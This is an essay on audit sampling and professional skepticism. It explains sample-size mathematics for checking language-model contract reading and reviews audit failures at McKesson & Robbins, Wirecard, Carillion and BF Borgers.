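The draft of ISA 520 would require auditors using substantive analytical procedures to form an expectation precise enough to detect a misstatement. They would also have to set a threshold, no higher than performance materiality, for the difference they will accept without investigation. They would then investigate any larger difference to determine whether a misstatement exists.

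In the example, performance materiality is $2 million. If the auditor predicts revenue of $497 million and the company reports $500 million, the cap would require the auditor to investigate the $3 million difference. Without the cap, an auditor who set the threshold at 1% of revenue, or $5 million, would not have to investigate it. The cap gives inspectors a clear limit to enforce, and an auditor seems to have little reason to ignore a difference larger than the misstatement they are trying to detect.

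Some auditors may find the requirement expensive to meet for large, volatile accounts. Predicting $500 million of revenue to within $2 million requires an error of no more than 0.4%, which few analyses of monthly totals can achieve. Those auditors would need more detailed data or a test of details. That is probably fair, because a rough prediction provides little evidence about whether revenue is misstated by $2 million.

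The cap could also be too high when an auditor divides an account into parts. If revenue is split into 20 product lines with a $2 million threshold for each, every line could be overstated by $1.9 million without triggering an investigation, and total revenue would be overstated by $38 million. The auditor would have to set lower thresholds for the individual lines or also compare the combined difference with the cap.

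## Checking by sample what the tool passed or read

In the example with two million sales, the matching tool passed 1.97 million, including 200 wrong ones. Nobody can open all the passed sales, so the auditor takes a sample.

Accountancy Age's *The end of sampling* (2025) argues that sampling is outdated, comparing it to "looking through a keyhole when the whole door is open", and calls on UK firms to test whole populations instead. That is reasonable where software can make the comparison for every item. But the auditor also needs to know whether the software compared the right things, or whether a language model interpreted the contracts correctly, and people can check that on only a limited number of documents.

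### From every entry to a sample

A British textbook of 1881 told auditors to examine all of a company's transactions, and a court judgment of 1885 described checking every item as the auditor's duty. Many auditors probably checked less than that without saying so. But Matthews (2006), using interviews, questionnaires and trade journals, found that British auditors typically still checked entries against vouchers and re-added the columns until the 1960s. As clients grew larger and more professional, auditors turned to sampling and to relying on the clients' own systems.

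Early samples, known as test checks, depended mostly on habit. An auditor might look at 5% of the cheques without knowing how likely that was to reveal an error. An American article applied probability to the question in 1933, but the US profession didn't seriously investigate the idea until later. Tucker and Lordi (1997), in *Early efforts of the U.S. public accounting profession*, trace the profession's interest partly to large companies already using statistical samples in their own accounting. Some people also doubted that a traditional sample would survive a statistician's criticism in court. Legal opinions that the AICPA obtained played a key part in the profession's acceptance of statistical sampling.

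The usual statistical formulas worked badly on accounts because most entries are right. If no item in a sample is wrong, a standard formula can give zero for both the total error and the uncertainty of that estimate, as if the auditor had checked everything. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a National Academies Press survey, reports that Kenneth Stringer of Haskins & Sells worked with Frederick Stephan of Princeton on a method that gives a sensible upper limit on the error even then. Tucker (1994) dates the firm's adoption of Stringer's plan to 1962. Auditors now call the method monetary-unit sampling.

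The debate over testing everything also predates AI. In 1998, Charles Chazen objected in a letter to the *Journal of Accountancy* that replacing samples with 100% testing could raise expectations of the audit to an unacceptable level.

### What the standards require of a sample

The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, dates from 1983, and the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025) is the British version of the international standard. Neither fixes a sample size. Both allow statistical sampling, which uses random selection and probability theory, and non-statistical sampling, which relies more on judgement. Either way, every item must have a chance of selection. Under ISA 530, if the company has lost a contract selected for the sample and no other procedure can replace the planned check, the auditor counts it as an error.

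Both standards also require the auditor to project errors from the sample to the population. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor examines 50 of 1,000 items and finds $3,000 of overstatement. The sample is a twentieth of the population, so the projected overstatement is $60,000. The auditor adds this to the errors found in any items examined in full, such as the flagged sales in the matching example. The total must be comfortably below the tolerable misstatement, because another sample might have given a higher figure.

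Under ISA 530, the auditor may leave an error out of the projection if it is an anomaly, meaning that it is demonstrably unrepresentative of the population. The standard describes such circumstances as "extremely rare" and requires the auditor to do extra work to reach a high degree of certainty that the error is unrepresentative.

### What 59 clean contracts show

Suppose a language model has read 4,000 sales contracts and recorded whether each one lets the customer return the goods. The auditor wants a random sample large enough that it will almost certainly include at least one misread contract if the model has misread 5% of them.

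The chance that a single random contract is right is then 95%. The chance that two are both right is 0.95 × 0.95, and the chance that *n* are all right is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. For any error rate *p*, the auditor sets this chance at 5% and solves for *n*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For an error rate of 5%, *n* is 58.4, which rounds up to 59. For 1%, it is 299. Unless there are few contracts, their number hardly affects the sample size, so 59 would work almost as well for 400,000 contracts as for 4,000. In a similar PCAOB example for tests of controls, an auditor who finds no failures in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a failure rate above 5% is acceptably low.

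If the model has read all 59 correctly, the auditor can be 95% confident that it has misread fewer than 200 of the 4,000. That still leaves room for a lot of errors:

| Misread contracts among the 4,000 | Chance that a random 59 includes none of them |
|---|---|
| 200 | 5% |
| 40 | 55% |
| 5 | 93% |
| 1 | 98.5% |

The result is also a rate, not an amount of money. The five misread contracts could include the one with the company's largest customer. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit sampling* (2023), which examined the methods of seven large UK firms, found that auditors often confuse these two kinds of conclusion. When one sample served both purposes, some teams selected only the smaller number of items needed to test whether the information was reliable, then drew a conclusion about the monetary value as well.

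The phrase "95% confident" is easy to misunderstand. The formula gives the chance of finding at least one error if the error rate is 5%, but the FRC explains that auditors take the phrase to mean a 95% probability that the balance isn't materially misstated. The probability that the model is sound also depends on what the auditor knew beforehand. Suppose there was a 90% chance that the model was misreading 5% of the contracts and a 10% chance that it was misreading none. If the auditor checked 59 contracts and found that the model had read them all correctly, the chance that it is misreading 5% would still be about 30%.

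### When the reviewer misses errors

The calculation above is correct only if the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If 5% of contracts contain an error and the reviewer notices only 60% of those errors, the reviewer will notice errors in only 3% of contracts. The chance of noticing none in a sample of 59 then rises to 17% (0.97 multiplied by itself 59 times), so confidence falls from 95% to 83%. The auditor would need to sample 99 contracts to bring it back to 95%.

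| Share of errors the reviewer notices | Confidence from 59 clean contracts | Contracts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 59 |
| 80% | 91% | 74 |
| 60% | 83% | 99 |
| 40% | 70% | 149 |
| 20% | 45% | 299 |

The larger samples help only if the reviewer misses errors more or less at random, for example because of tiredness. A reviewer who doesn't know that a "sale or return" clause affects revenue will miss it in every contract, and needs training or a second reader instead.

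AS 2315 warns that an auditor may test every transaction and still miss a material misstatement. But it also holds that planning, supervision and the proper conduct of a firm's practice can reduce non-sampling risk to a negligible level. An amended version of that paragraph takes effect on 15 December 2026. The standard's appendix then assumes that the risk is negligible in its formula for audit risk:

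audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × risk that other tests miss the misstatement × risk that the sample misses it

If software tests every item, the last term becomes zero, and so does the whole product. But no audit has zero risk. The matching tool in the example had no sampling risk and still passed 200 wrong sales.

The assumption did less harm when people read only a small part of the evidence. Suppose one of the 4,000 contracts contains a damaging clause. An auditor who reads 400 contracts and notices 60% of such clauses has a 6% chance of finding it. Training that raised the 60% to 90% would bring the chance to only 9%, because the contract usually isn't in the sample. If a tool reads all 4,000 and flags 80% of such clauses, and the same auditor reviews the flags, the training would raise the chance from 48% to 72%, a gain of 24 percentage points instead of three.

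Firms could measure how often their reviewers miss errors by planting some, though AS 2315 doesn't ask them to. A central team would copy the model's output, change some correct answers to wrong ones, and mix them into the reviewer's work. If the reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 60%. With only 20 errors, though, the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, and the sample needed from 73 to 165 contracts. If the reviewers catch 60 of 100, the range for the rate narrows to roughly 50–70%, and the range for the sample to 85–119 contracts. Few audit teams could plant 100 errors in one review, so a firm would have to pool results from many audits.

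Planted errors also improve the estimate of real ones. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 of the 4,000 contracts and finds six real errors, which projects to 80 misread contracts. If the reviewer catches 60% of planted errors, the 300 probably contained about ten real ones, and the projection rises to about 133.

The planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. An exception missing from a summary is harder to notice than a refund period changed from 30 days to 300, so a firm should report the detection rate for each kind of error. Reviewers who know they are being tested may try harder than usual, which is a reason to plant errors regularly. The team should alter only copies of the tool's output, never the client's documents, and remove every planted error before anyone relies on the file.

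### Sampling dollars instead of sales

For the $482 million of sales that the matching tool passed, the auditor cares more about the amount of misstatement than the number of wrong sales. Monetary-unit sampling therefore treats each recorded dollar as an item. The auditor lists the sales, picks a random starting dollar, then selects further dollars at a fixed interval and examines the sales they belong to. A $50,000 sale is 1,000 times as likely to be selected as a $50 sale.

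If the tolerable misstatement in these sales is $2.5 million and the auditor expects to find no errors, the sample size is:

*n* = recorded value × 3.0 ÷ tolerable misstatement = 482 × 3.0 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 579

The factor of 3.0 is −ln(0.05), rounded, and comes from the same reasoning as the contract formula. If $2.5 million of the $482 million is false, about 0.5% of the dollars are wrong, and a random sample of 579 dollars has a 5% chance of missing them all. The sampling interval is about $832,000, so the sample will include every sale larger than that.

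The sample grows as the tolerable misstatement shrinks. The sample would be 723 with the $2 million tolerable misstatement set for all sales in the earlier example. Under AS 2315, the tolerable misstatement for part of an account should ordinarily be lower than for the whole account, which would increase the sample further.

If all 579 sales are right, the auditor can be 95% confident that the passed sales are overstated by less than $2.5 million. But at the average value of about $245, the 200 wrong sales total only $49,000 even if each is wrong in full, and the sample has only about a 6% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditor would need a random sample of about 29,000 sales. At ten minutes each, checking them would take nearly as long as opening all 30,000 flagged items. The auditor doesn't need a sample that large for the opinion on the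 accounts, because $49,000 is far below the tolerable misstatement.

A monetary-unit sample is more likely to include larger errors. If the passed sales included 40 invented ones of $50,000 each, the monetary-unit sample would have a 91% chance of including at least one, compared with about 1% for a random sample of 579 sales. The reviewer would still have to recognise it, and if the reviewer notices 60% of false sales, the chance of finding at least one falls to 76%.

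The method also suits accounts in which large items are wrong more often than small ones. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* reports on 55 sets of receivables (amounts customers owe) in which the median error rate was 2.4% of items but 4.0% of dollars. These rates are probably higher than usual because the researchers used data with many errors.

Monetary-unit sampling is much worse at finding understatement than overstatement. A $90,000 sale that the company recorded as $900 has only about a 0.1% chance of selection, and a sale recorded at zero has no chance.

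A single small error can also change the conclusion. Suppose one selected sale was recorded at $1,000 but should have been $750. It is overstated by 25%, so the auditor projects a misstatement of 25% of the interval, or about $208,000. The 95% upper limit on misstatement rises to about $2.86 million, above the $2.5 million the auditor can accept. An auditor who expects a few errors should therefore plan a larger sample.

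### How firms justify smaller samples

A sample of 579 is much larger than most auditors use. For *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) surveyed sampling experts at the four largest audit firms and two other international firms. Typical samples for tests of details ranged from one to 200 items, and most were between 10 and 100. On $482 million of sales with the same tolerable misstatement, a sample of 100 items with no misstatements would give only 40% confidence.

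| Confidence the sample must give | Items needed from the $482 million |
|---|---|
| 95% | 579 |
| 90% | 444 |
| 70% | 233 |
| 50% | 134 |
| 30% | 69 |

Firms accept lower confidence from the sample when they think other work has provided the rest of the assurance they need. One firm in the survey allowed 30% confidence where risks were low and analytical procedures were effective. Under the PCAOB's formula, an auditor might accept a 5% audit risk, set inherent risk at its maximum and control risk at 50%, and put the chance that other tests miss the misstatement at 30%. The auditor could then accept a 33% risk that the sample misses it too, which reduces the sample from 579 items to 212.

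When the FRC gave the seven firms' calculators a population of £31.5 million, performance materiality of £1.2 million, a significant risk and no other evidence, they gave sample sizes of 71 to 79 items. The formula with a factor of 3.0 gives 79. So the firms largely agree on how large a sample must be when it is the only evidence, and much of the variation in practice comes from how much they reduce it because of other work.

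That credit is hard to measure. The firms allowed 40–60% confidence for substantive analytical procedures and 20–60% for data analytics. In an FRC example, tests of controls supply 60% and the sample 30%. If the two fail independently, together they give 72% (1 − 0.4 × 0.7). That is about what firms want for a medium risk, but well short of the 90–95% they want for a significant one. The FRC found that audit teams often gave no reason for the credit they took, and some tested too few items as a result. A few tested more than they needed to.

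Full-population tests make this problem worse. If an auditor samples the passed sales to check the matching tool, then reduces the sample because the tool has already tested those sales, the auditor is relying on the tool's own work to justify checking it less. A bank's own payment data would be a better reason for a smaller sample, since it could show that the tool was wrong.

### Errors with a common cause

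A language model that misreads a clause is likely to misread it wherever the same wording appears. Many human errors are independent of one another, so a clerk who mistypes one invoice may type the next one correctly.

This doesn't in itself spoil a random sample. If the model misreads one refund clause in all 200 contracts that contain it, 59 random contracts still have a 95% chance of including one of them. The difficulty comes with rarer wording. Suppose the 4,000 contracts divide like this:

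| Type of contract | Number | Expected in a random 59 | Chance that the 59 include none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard template | 3,000 | 44 | Almost zero |
| Terms negotiated with the customer | 700 | 10 | Almost zero |
| Old scanned contracts | 200 | 3 | 5% |
| Contracts in another language | 60 | 1 | 41% |
| Later amendments | 40 | 1 | 55% |

The model could misread every amendment, and the auditor would more likely than not see none of them. Reading another 50 contracts at random would mostly add more copies of the standard template. Stratifying the sample, which means dividing the contracts into groups and sampling each group, would work better. Taking ten contracts from each of the three smallest groups would add only 30 to the number the auditor reads. If the model has misread a whole group, a competent reader should notice the problem in the first contract from that group.

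Ten clean contracts are much weaker evidence about scattered errors, since up to about a quarter of a group could still be wrong. Under ISA 530, the auditor can also project a group's results only to that group. Reading all 40 amendments may be simplest.

The auditor should group contracts by wording as well as by type, because two law firms may express the same refund right differently. Software can sort the documents by similarity, but the auditor shouldn't use the model under test for this. If that model mistakes an amendment for a standard contract, it will also put the amendment in the wrong group.

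Common causes can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. An auditor who checks 20 clauses in each of 15 contracts makes 300 checks, which seems enough to put the error rate below 1%. But if all 15 contracts use the same template, the model has mostly repeated the same 20 readings, and the checks provide little evidence about other wording.

However, one error found in the sample can lead auditors to the rest. ISA 530 suggests that auditors who notice errors with a common feature may identify every item that shares it and extend their work to those items. If the contracts are digital, a text search might find all 200 copies of the clause in minutes.

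### How auditors sample in practice

In *Audit sampling research*, a review of earlier studies, Elder, Akresh and colleagues (2013) concluded that auditors may underestimate risk to do less testing, sometimes fail to project errors, and are prone to bias when evaluating non-statistical samples. They cautioned that some of the research on underestimating risk predated newer standards and regulation.

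Selection is the easiest of these weaknesses to fix. *Sampling practices of auditors in public accounting, industry, and government* (Hall and colleagues, 2002) surveyed auditors, who said that most of their samples relied on non-statistical methods. Many auditors select items haphazardly, which means without a system but while trying to avoid bias. Five of the six firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed allowed this in tests of controls, and only one of the five required a larger sample to compensate. In several inspections, the FRC found that a team's calculator recorded the selection as "random" when the team had chosen the items haphazardly.

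A person choosing contracts this way may unintentionally skip the long ones, which may be the hardest for the model. Auditors have little excuse for choosing this way when a tool has already processed a complete list, because a spreadsheet can draw a random sample in seconds. All seven firms told the FRC they would consider making random selection their clearly preferred method.

Auditors have more trouble with the errors they find. All six firms in the 2015 survey generally required teams to project sample errors to the population, but their experts described teams that didn't because the error in the sample was small. One said that "most auditors cannot manually recalculate the projection". The firms also differed on whether teams could leave out errors they considered isolated. One prohibited it. Another said that its teams did so less than half of the time they sampled in substantive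 testing, and didn't have to consult anyone outside the team. "Less than half" is vague, but it seems more frequent than the "extremely rare" cases described in ISA 530.

The survey covers what six experts said about their firms' policies, so it can't show how often teams followed those policies. Durney, Elder and Glover (2014), in *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling*, examined 160 sampling applications. Compared with earlier research, they found lower error rates, larger samples, and auditors evaluating errors more in line with the standards. They suggest that, with so few errors, older criticisms of audit sampling may not matter much for most samples. However, the data come from one large firm, and studies of this kind generally count only the errors that auditors noticed.

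Low error rates are also less reassuring when a language model has done the reading. An auditor who finds one misread refund clause in a sample of 59 contracts should search the other 3,941 for the same wording and read several of the matches before treating the error as a one-off, the way they might treat a clerk's typing error.

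## How auditors have failed to question what they were shown

An auditor who treats a misread refund clause as a one-off has noticed the error but explained it away. Auditors have also explained away much larger problems, including the fact that their own colleagues could not find a major business partner.

ISA 200 treats professional skepticism as an attitude, and adds alertness to signs of possible misstatement to the questioning mind and critical assessment of evidence. An inspector can't observe an attitude, only what the auditor did and wrote down. "Lack of skepticism" also covers failures that have little in common:

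- **Not noticing:** the auditor misses a sign of trouble, perhaps because nobody opened the document that contained it.
- **Explaining away:** the auditor sees the sign and accepts an answer that doesn't settle it.
- **Signing without looking:** the auditor signs for work or a review that never took place.

Training can help auditors notice more problems. It probably helps less when an auditor has already seen the problem but has a deadline in three days, and not at all when the auditor never opened the file.

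### McKesson and Robbins, 1938

McKesson & Robbins was a large American drug company whose president was a convicted swindler using the false name Donald Coster. Its crude-drug department claimed to buy goods from five Canadian suppliers, keep them in the suppliers' warehouses and sell them through an agent, but the goods did not exist. When the fraud came out in December 1938, about $19 million of the company's $87 million in assets turned out to be fictitious, roughly half of it inventory and half money owed by customers.

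The auditors, Price Waterhouse, had seen invoices and shipping advices on properly printed forms, and these agreed with the ledger. They had not visited the warehouses or written to the customers, and the profession's rules did not require them to. The company's treasurer, Julian Thompson, found out more by checking with an outsider. He took the credit reports on the sales agent to Dun & Bradstreet, whose name was on them, and learned that the credit agency had not written them.

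In its 1940 report on the case, the SEC criticised the auditors for a lack of vigilance and inquisitiveness. The profession had already changed its rules. In *Extensions of Auditing Procedure* (1939), the American Institute of Accountants, a forerunner of the AICPA, told auditors to observe inventory counts and to confirm debts directly with customers wherever practicable and reasonable.

### Wirecard, 2014 to 2018

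Wirecard was a German company that processed card payments for online merchants. It said that partners in Dubai, the Philippines and Singapore handled some of these payments and owed it a commission. In Wirecard's accounts, this business produced half of the company's revenue and all of its profit, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*. In June 2020 Wirecard disclosed that €1.9 billion of cash linked to the business did not exist, and it became insolvent. EY had given the company's accounts clean audit opinions for almost a decade.

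The most detailed account of those audits is Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021), which four German auditors wrote for a parliamentary committee after reviewing EY's files. They followed the profession's principle that undocumented work counts as not done. They did not judge any audit as a whole and could not rule out that other papers existed.

One partner, PayEasy, owed Wirecard €62.5 million at the end of 2014, about 18% of everything customers owed the group. EY's forensic staff in Germany could not establish that PayEasy existed, so in March 2015 they asked colleagues in Manila to check. One of them went to the address Wirecard had supplied and found that PayEasy had moved out. Its website didn't work and its telephone was always busy. The companies registry still listed the firm, but the newest document it held on PayEasy dated from 2011.

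On the morning the last of these findings arrived, EY also received an email from someone who signed as PayEasy's financial controller and blamed the registry's records. The email had come through Wirecard's chief operating officer, Jan Marsalek, and then the chief financial officer. Rödl & Partner found no sign that EY checked the email. EY nevertheless recorded no objections in its memo on the partners. When another company paid €23 million on PayEasy's behalf, an auditor noted that the payer was an unknown third party, but the file contains no further work on this.

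The audit of Wirecard's 2016 accounts is an even clearer case of auditors explaining away warnings. A partner in EY's Indian firm had reported allegations that senior Wirecard managers secretly held a stake in the seller of Indian companies Wirecard had bought, and that somebody was inventing revenue at those companies to raise the purchase price. A second Indian partner backed the account. EY's forensic team began an investigation in September 2016 but had great trouble getting documents from Wirecard.

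| Date in 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 March | EY tells the chief financial officer that the evidence for some revenue of 2015 and 2016 is inadequate |
| 29 March | EY lists more than 20 open questions and warns that it may qualify its opinion, which would tell readers it couldn't clear part of the accounts |
| 2 April | EY leaves its risk rating for Wirecard at "moderate" |
| 4 April | The forensic team reports signs that somebody had deliberately raised the Indian profits, and lists three other allegations as unresolved |
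| 5 April | EY gives the group accounts a clean opinion |

In that last week, EY obtained mostly spoken and written statements from Wirecard's management. An executive whom the whistleblower had accused was among those who signed a written denial. The audit team had to answer eight findings on the Indian revenue, and seven of its answers began "We understand from the various discussions". The team's own planning slides had ranked management's statements below evidence from outsiders. The team also counted its own estimate of the revenue as evidence, although the estimate differed from the recorded figure by 46%.

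The forensic team finished a year later without holding some of the planned interviews, and neither confirmed nor refuted the allegations. The audit team again recorded no effect on the accounts.

More reviewers did not help. In March 2016, ten experienced professionals prepared or approved a memo on how Wirecard should account for the partner business, though some covered only parts of it. Much of the memo rested on what management had told EY. If ten reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of catching an error, the chance that all of them would miss it would be only about 3% (0.7^10). But if management's statement is false and nobody looks beyond it, ten reviewers are barely more likely to catch the error than one.

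Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*. The regulator also penalised five individual auditors, as Compliance Week's *EY Germany receives two-year ban over Wirecard audit work* reports. EY has repeatedly said that the Wirecard fraud deceived it and that its auditors acted professionally and in good faith.

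### Carillion, 2014 to 2016

Carillion, which built and ran British hospitals, roads and railways, collapsed in January 2018. Its profit depended on forecasts of what each contract would finally earn and cost. Its auditor, KPMG, rated contracts as a significant risk.

For Carillion's 2016 accounts, KPMG's audit team listed contracts on which more than £600 million was exposed to the risk of loss, including over £250 million on those it considered most uncertain. Carillion had set aside £50.1 million, about 8% of the total exposure listed. KPMG accepted this as reasonable, but the Financial Reporting Council's *Summary of Findings in Decision 1* concludes that KPMG's evidence did not support the decision. A provision of that size could be right if most of the risks were remote, but accepting it required evidence that they were.

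KPMG's pension specialists gave a similar warning. They judged Carillion's assumptions to be "at the extreme weak limit", and moving some of them to the middle of the specialists' range would have added at least £200 million to the company's liabilities. KPMG also tested only selected contracts in detail and had very little evidence about the rest, which brought in over £1.4 billion of revenue in 2016.

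In the same audit, the lead partner sometimes told the team to record a review of working papers without making sure that the review had happened. In several areas, the team finished procedures more than six weeks after the date of the audit report, but the file showed them as finished before that date.

The FRC fined KPMG £21 million over its auditing of Carillion, a record at the time (Nagarajan, 2023, *KPMG U.K. Fined a Record £21 Million Over Carillion Audit Scandal*). In a separate case, the FRC fined KPMG because its staff had misled inspectors who were reviewing the 2016 audit. That fine was £14.4 million after a reduction for self-reporting and co-operation, according to Fountain Court Chambers, whose barristers acted for the FRC. The lead partner was excluded from the profession for ten years.

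### BF Borgers, 2021 to 2023

BF Borgers was an American audit firm with hundreds of clients that filed accounts with the SEC. The SEC (2024) found that the firm's staff, at the owner's direction, copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The papers described planning meetings that nobody had held. They also stated that the owner, as partner in charge, and a quality reviewer had approved the work.

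At least 75% of the filings that used the firm's work, from 369 clients, included audits or reviews that broke PCAOB standards. According to Mondaq, a single staff member used several usernames to sign off all the papers for an audit within seconds of each other. Without admitting or denying the findings, the firm and its owner agreed to pay a combined $14 million and accept permanent suspensions from practising before the SEC.

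Hardly anyone in this case was looking at evidence, so it would be odd to call the problem a shortage of skepticism. The case matters here because an outsider could learn so little from a complete file. An audit with every box ticked and every review signed may have involved no thought at all, and the same will be true when people approve AI output by the hundred.

### A required act or a required attitude

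The response to McKesson required auditors to attend stock counts and write to customers, and an inspector can check whether they did. Many later responses have focused mainly on auditors' attitude. The PCAOB issued a staff alert on professional skepticism in 2012, and the FRC put more emphasis on skepticism when it revised its fraud standard in 2021. Regulators have also added specific duties. For example, the PCAOB decided in 2023 to extend AS 2310, its rule on confirming debts, to cash.

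The required act should work better because it doesn't depend on the auditor being suspicious, which is hard for someone who has to work with the client again next year. An auditor who must write to the bank can do so without accusing anyone. At McKesson, visiting the warehouses would very likely have ended the fraud.

Wirecard offers some support too. Alexander Geschonneck, who led KPMG's special investigation of the company in 2019 and 2020, told the German parliament that there were no bank documents for the supposed accounts for 2016 to 2018. An ordinary request to a bank revealed more than years of discussion with management, and the NZ Herald reports that Geschonneck called KPMG's own checks "not rocket science".

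But this evidence comes only from frauds that were eventually discovered. Nobody has compared similar audits under the two kinds of rule, and the frauds that a stock count prevented leave no record. Confirmations have also failed badly, including at Wirecard.

In February 2016, EY wrote to a third party, the Singapore company Citadelle, about cash it supposedly held in trust for Wirecard. According to Singapore Law Watch, prosecutors said that Marsalek supplied draft wording, and that Citadelle's director put it on company letterhead and emailed three letters to EY on 29 March. EY acknowledged the letters the same day, but all three balances were false.

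Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026) reports 13 such letters, covering more than €1.1 billion. The director was sentenced to ten years in prison, and a British businessman to six and a half years for instigating five of the letters. Both said they would appeal. An outsider can also sign a letter without checking its contents. Singapore Police Force's *Director Convicted And Jailed Four Weeks For Failing To Use Reasonable Diligence* (2024) reports that the director's brother, who ran another company, was jailed for four weeks for failing to use reasonable diligence when signing letters to Wirecard.

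EY had reasons to doubt the letters. Rödl & Partner found that those for 2015 and 2016 were not addressed to EY. It also found that EY's background check had identified a man with the same name as Citadelle's director as company secretary of one of Wirecard's partners. Two letters dated 2 December 2016 carried signatures and stamps that someone had pasted into the PDF in February 2017. In one, a reader could drag the signature around the page with a mouse.

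Two older frauds relied on intercepting requests for bank confirmation. The auditors of a subsidiary of Parmalat, an Italian dairy group that collapsed in 2003, sent a request through the company's own mail and got back a forged letter for almost €4 billion. At Peregrine Financial, an American futures broker, the owner gave a post office box as the bank's address and answered the requests himself for years. In 2012 the industry's self-regulator switched to an electronic system that reached the real bank, and the fraud collapsed almost at once. Peregrine is probably the best evidence for specific rules, because only the way the request was sent had changed.

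A confirmation works if the auditor asks whoever holds the money, sends the request by a route the company can't interfere with, and follows up anything odd in the reply. A rule can require the first two and inspectors can check them, but the third takes skepticism. At Wirecard, EY asked the trustee instead of the bank and didn't follow up the oddities. It also wrote to customers who owed €11.3 million, got answers for only 10% of that amount, and relied on internal notes from Marsalek for the rest.

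Carillion shows the limits of outside confirmation. A customer can say whether it has agreed to pay a disputed claim, but no outsider can confirm what a half-built hospital will cost to finish. KPMG even knew that one customer in Qatar had not yet agreed to over £100 million of claims and changes that Carillion had counted. A useful rule would make auditors put their judgments in writing. For example, it could have required the team to give a probability and a likely loss for each contract on its list, add them up, and explain any large gap from the £50.1 million. A reviewer could then have challenged specific figures, although auditors could still have chosen convenient probabilities.

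Requiring auditors to perform specific acts seems to work better than asking them to be skeptical when an independent outsider knows the answer, and some of that advantage remains when nobody does. Auditors can fake these acts, as BF Borgers did with its planning meetings. But a false claim to have performed an act leaves traces, such as a dozen signatures within seconds, unlike a false claim to have been skeptical.

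### Why auditors stop asking

Beasley, Carcello, Hermanson and colleagues (2013), in *An Analysis of Alleged Auditor Deficiencies in SEC Fraud Investigations*, studied SEC actions against auditors from 1998 to 2010 that involved fraudulent accounts. They found 87 cases, set aside six in which there had been no real audit, and recorded what the SEC alleged in the other 81:

| Alleged deficiency | Share of the 81 cases |
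|---|---|
| Too little sound evidence | 73% |
| Lack of due professional care | 67% |
| Too little professional skepticism | 60% |
| Too little evidence to support management's statements | 54% |

The categories overlap, since an auditor who accepts a manager's word without support could appear in all four rows. The SEC also chose the labels after it knew about the fraud, when missed signs look more obvious. The study has no comparison group, and auditors may accept management's statements just as readily on thousands of audits where the statements are true. The figures describe how failed audits look to a regulator, but they are weaker evidence of why those audits failed.

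Surveys of auditors give more direct evidence of the causes. *The Independent Auditor's Work Environment* (Rhode, 1978) surveyed members of the profession for a commission set up by the AICPA. Nearly 60% admitted that they had at some time signed off a required audit step without completing it or noting the omission. Researchers call this premature sign-off. Respondents commonly blamed it on time budgets, the hours a firm allows for each part of an audit.

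Kelley and Margheim (1990) asked staff auditors about one audit, and 54% reported at least one act that reduced its quality, such as accepting a weak explanation or reviewing a document superficially. Such acts became more common as the budget tightened, then less common once it was so tight that staff gave up on meeting it. Otley and Pierce (1996) surveyed senior auditors at large firms in Ireland and found no such decline, as tighter budgets went with more of these acts.

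These surveys are old, rely on people admitting misconduct, and define it differently, so their percentages can't be compared to show a trend. But in all of them, the behaviour was common among ordinary auditors. It could easily start because an auditor who skips a step usually finds that nothing bad happens.

Firms can discourage skepticism even when auditors have time for it. In experiments reported in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Jackson, Schaefer and colleagues, 2016), experienced auditors evaluated a subordinate who had noticed an inconsistency and spent extra time investigating it. The subordinate's conduct was the same in both versions, but the investigation uncovered a misstatement in one and an innocent explanation in the other. Evaluators gave lower ratings when there was no misstatement, although the decision to investigate had been just as sensible.

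It is easier to be harsh about someone in a hypothetical case than about a colleague, and real evaluations draw on a year's work, but the design isolates the problem well. Since most odd-looking items have innocent explanations, a firm that judges people this way will penalize the skepticism it says it wants. Rewards may not easily fix this. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism? It Depends* (Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, 2022) found that rewards did not reliably make auditors more skeptical on a later audit.

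### What carries over to AI output

The penalty for false alarms applies in almost the same way when AI flags the items. In the earlier example of two million sales, 94% of the flagged items were correct. A junior auditor who spends ten minutes on each of 100 flagged items will therefore spend nearly 16 hours on items that turn out to be fine. If the manager sees those hours as waste, the junior will learn to clear flags faster, which will also make the file look better. Firms that use such tools should rate people on whether a follow-up was reasonable and properly done, so somebody has to read a few of the follow-ups that found nothing.

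Workload and deadline pressure also persist when AI reviews the evidence. The auditors in the time-budget surveys cut corners on work designed for people, and auditors now have far more to follow up by the same deadline. Premature sign-off has become easier because accepting an AI's draft conclusion takes one click. It's also harder to spot because the file contains finished work, even though the reviewer hasn't read it.

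Auditors probably also defer to AI output that sounds confident, though experiments with such output are better evidence for this than old frauds. EY's team had a fluent answer for each awkward finding. A language model can produce one for every flagged item, without the hesitation or known past errors that might make a reviewer doubt it. The Manila visit suggests that when a tool explains why a delivery note is missing, the reviewer should look for something the tool didn't write, such as the carrier's record.

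Better detection alone would have done little for Wirecard's 2016 audit, because EY already had 20 open questions and a report from its own forensic team. More warnings don't help an auditor who is prepared to accept management's word on each of them. Software could easily have found the pasted signatures, and a tool that checks every confirmation for them is still well worth having.

The comparison is weaker on motive. Marsalek had a reason to deceive EY and could adapt to whatever it asked for. A program that reads contracts has no financial interest in the client's revenue, and it doesn't adjust its mistakes to avoid the auditor's sample. The firm can run the tool again, plant errors in its output or compare it with another tool, none of which it could do with an executive. Auditors can also challenge the tool without the awkwardness of telling a client's finance director that they don't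 believe them. In these respects an AI's errors should be easier to catch than a determined fraud, though the tool may still be reading documents that a fraudster prepared.

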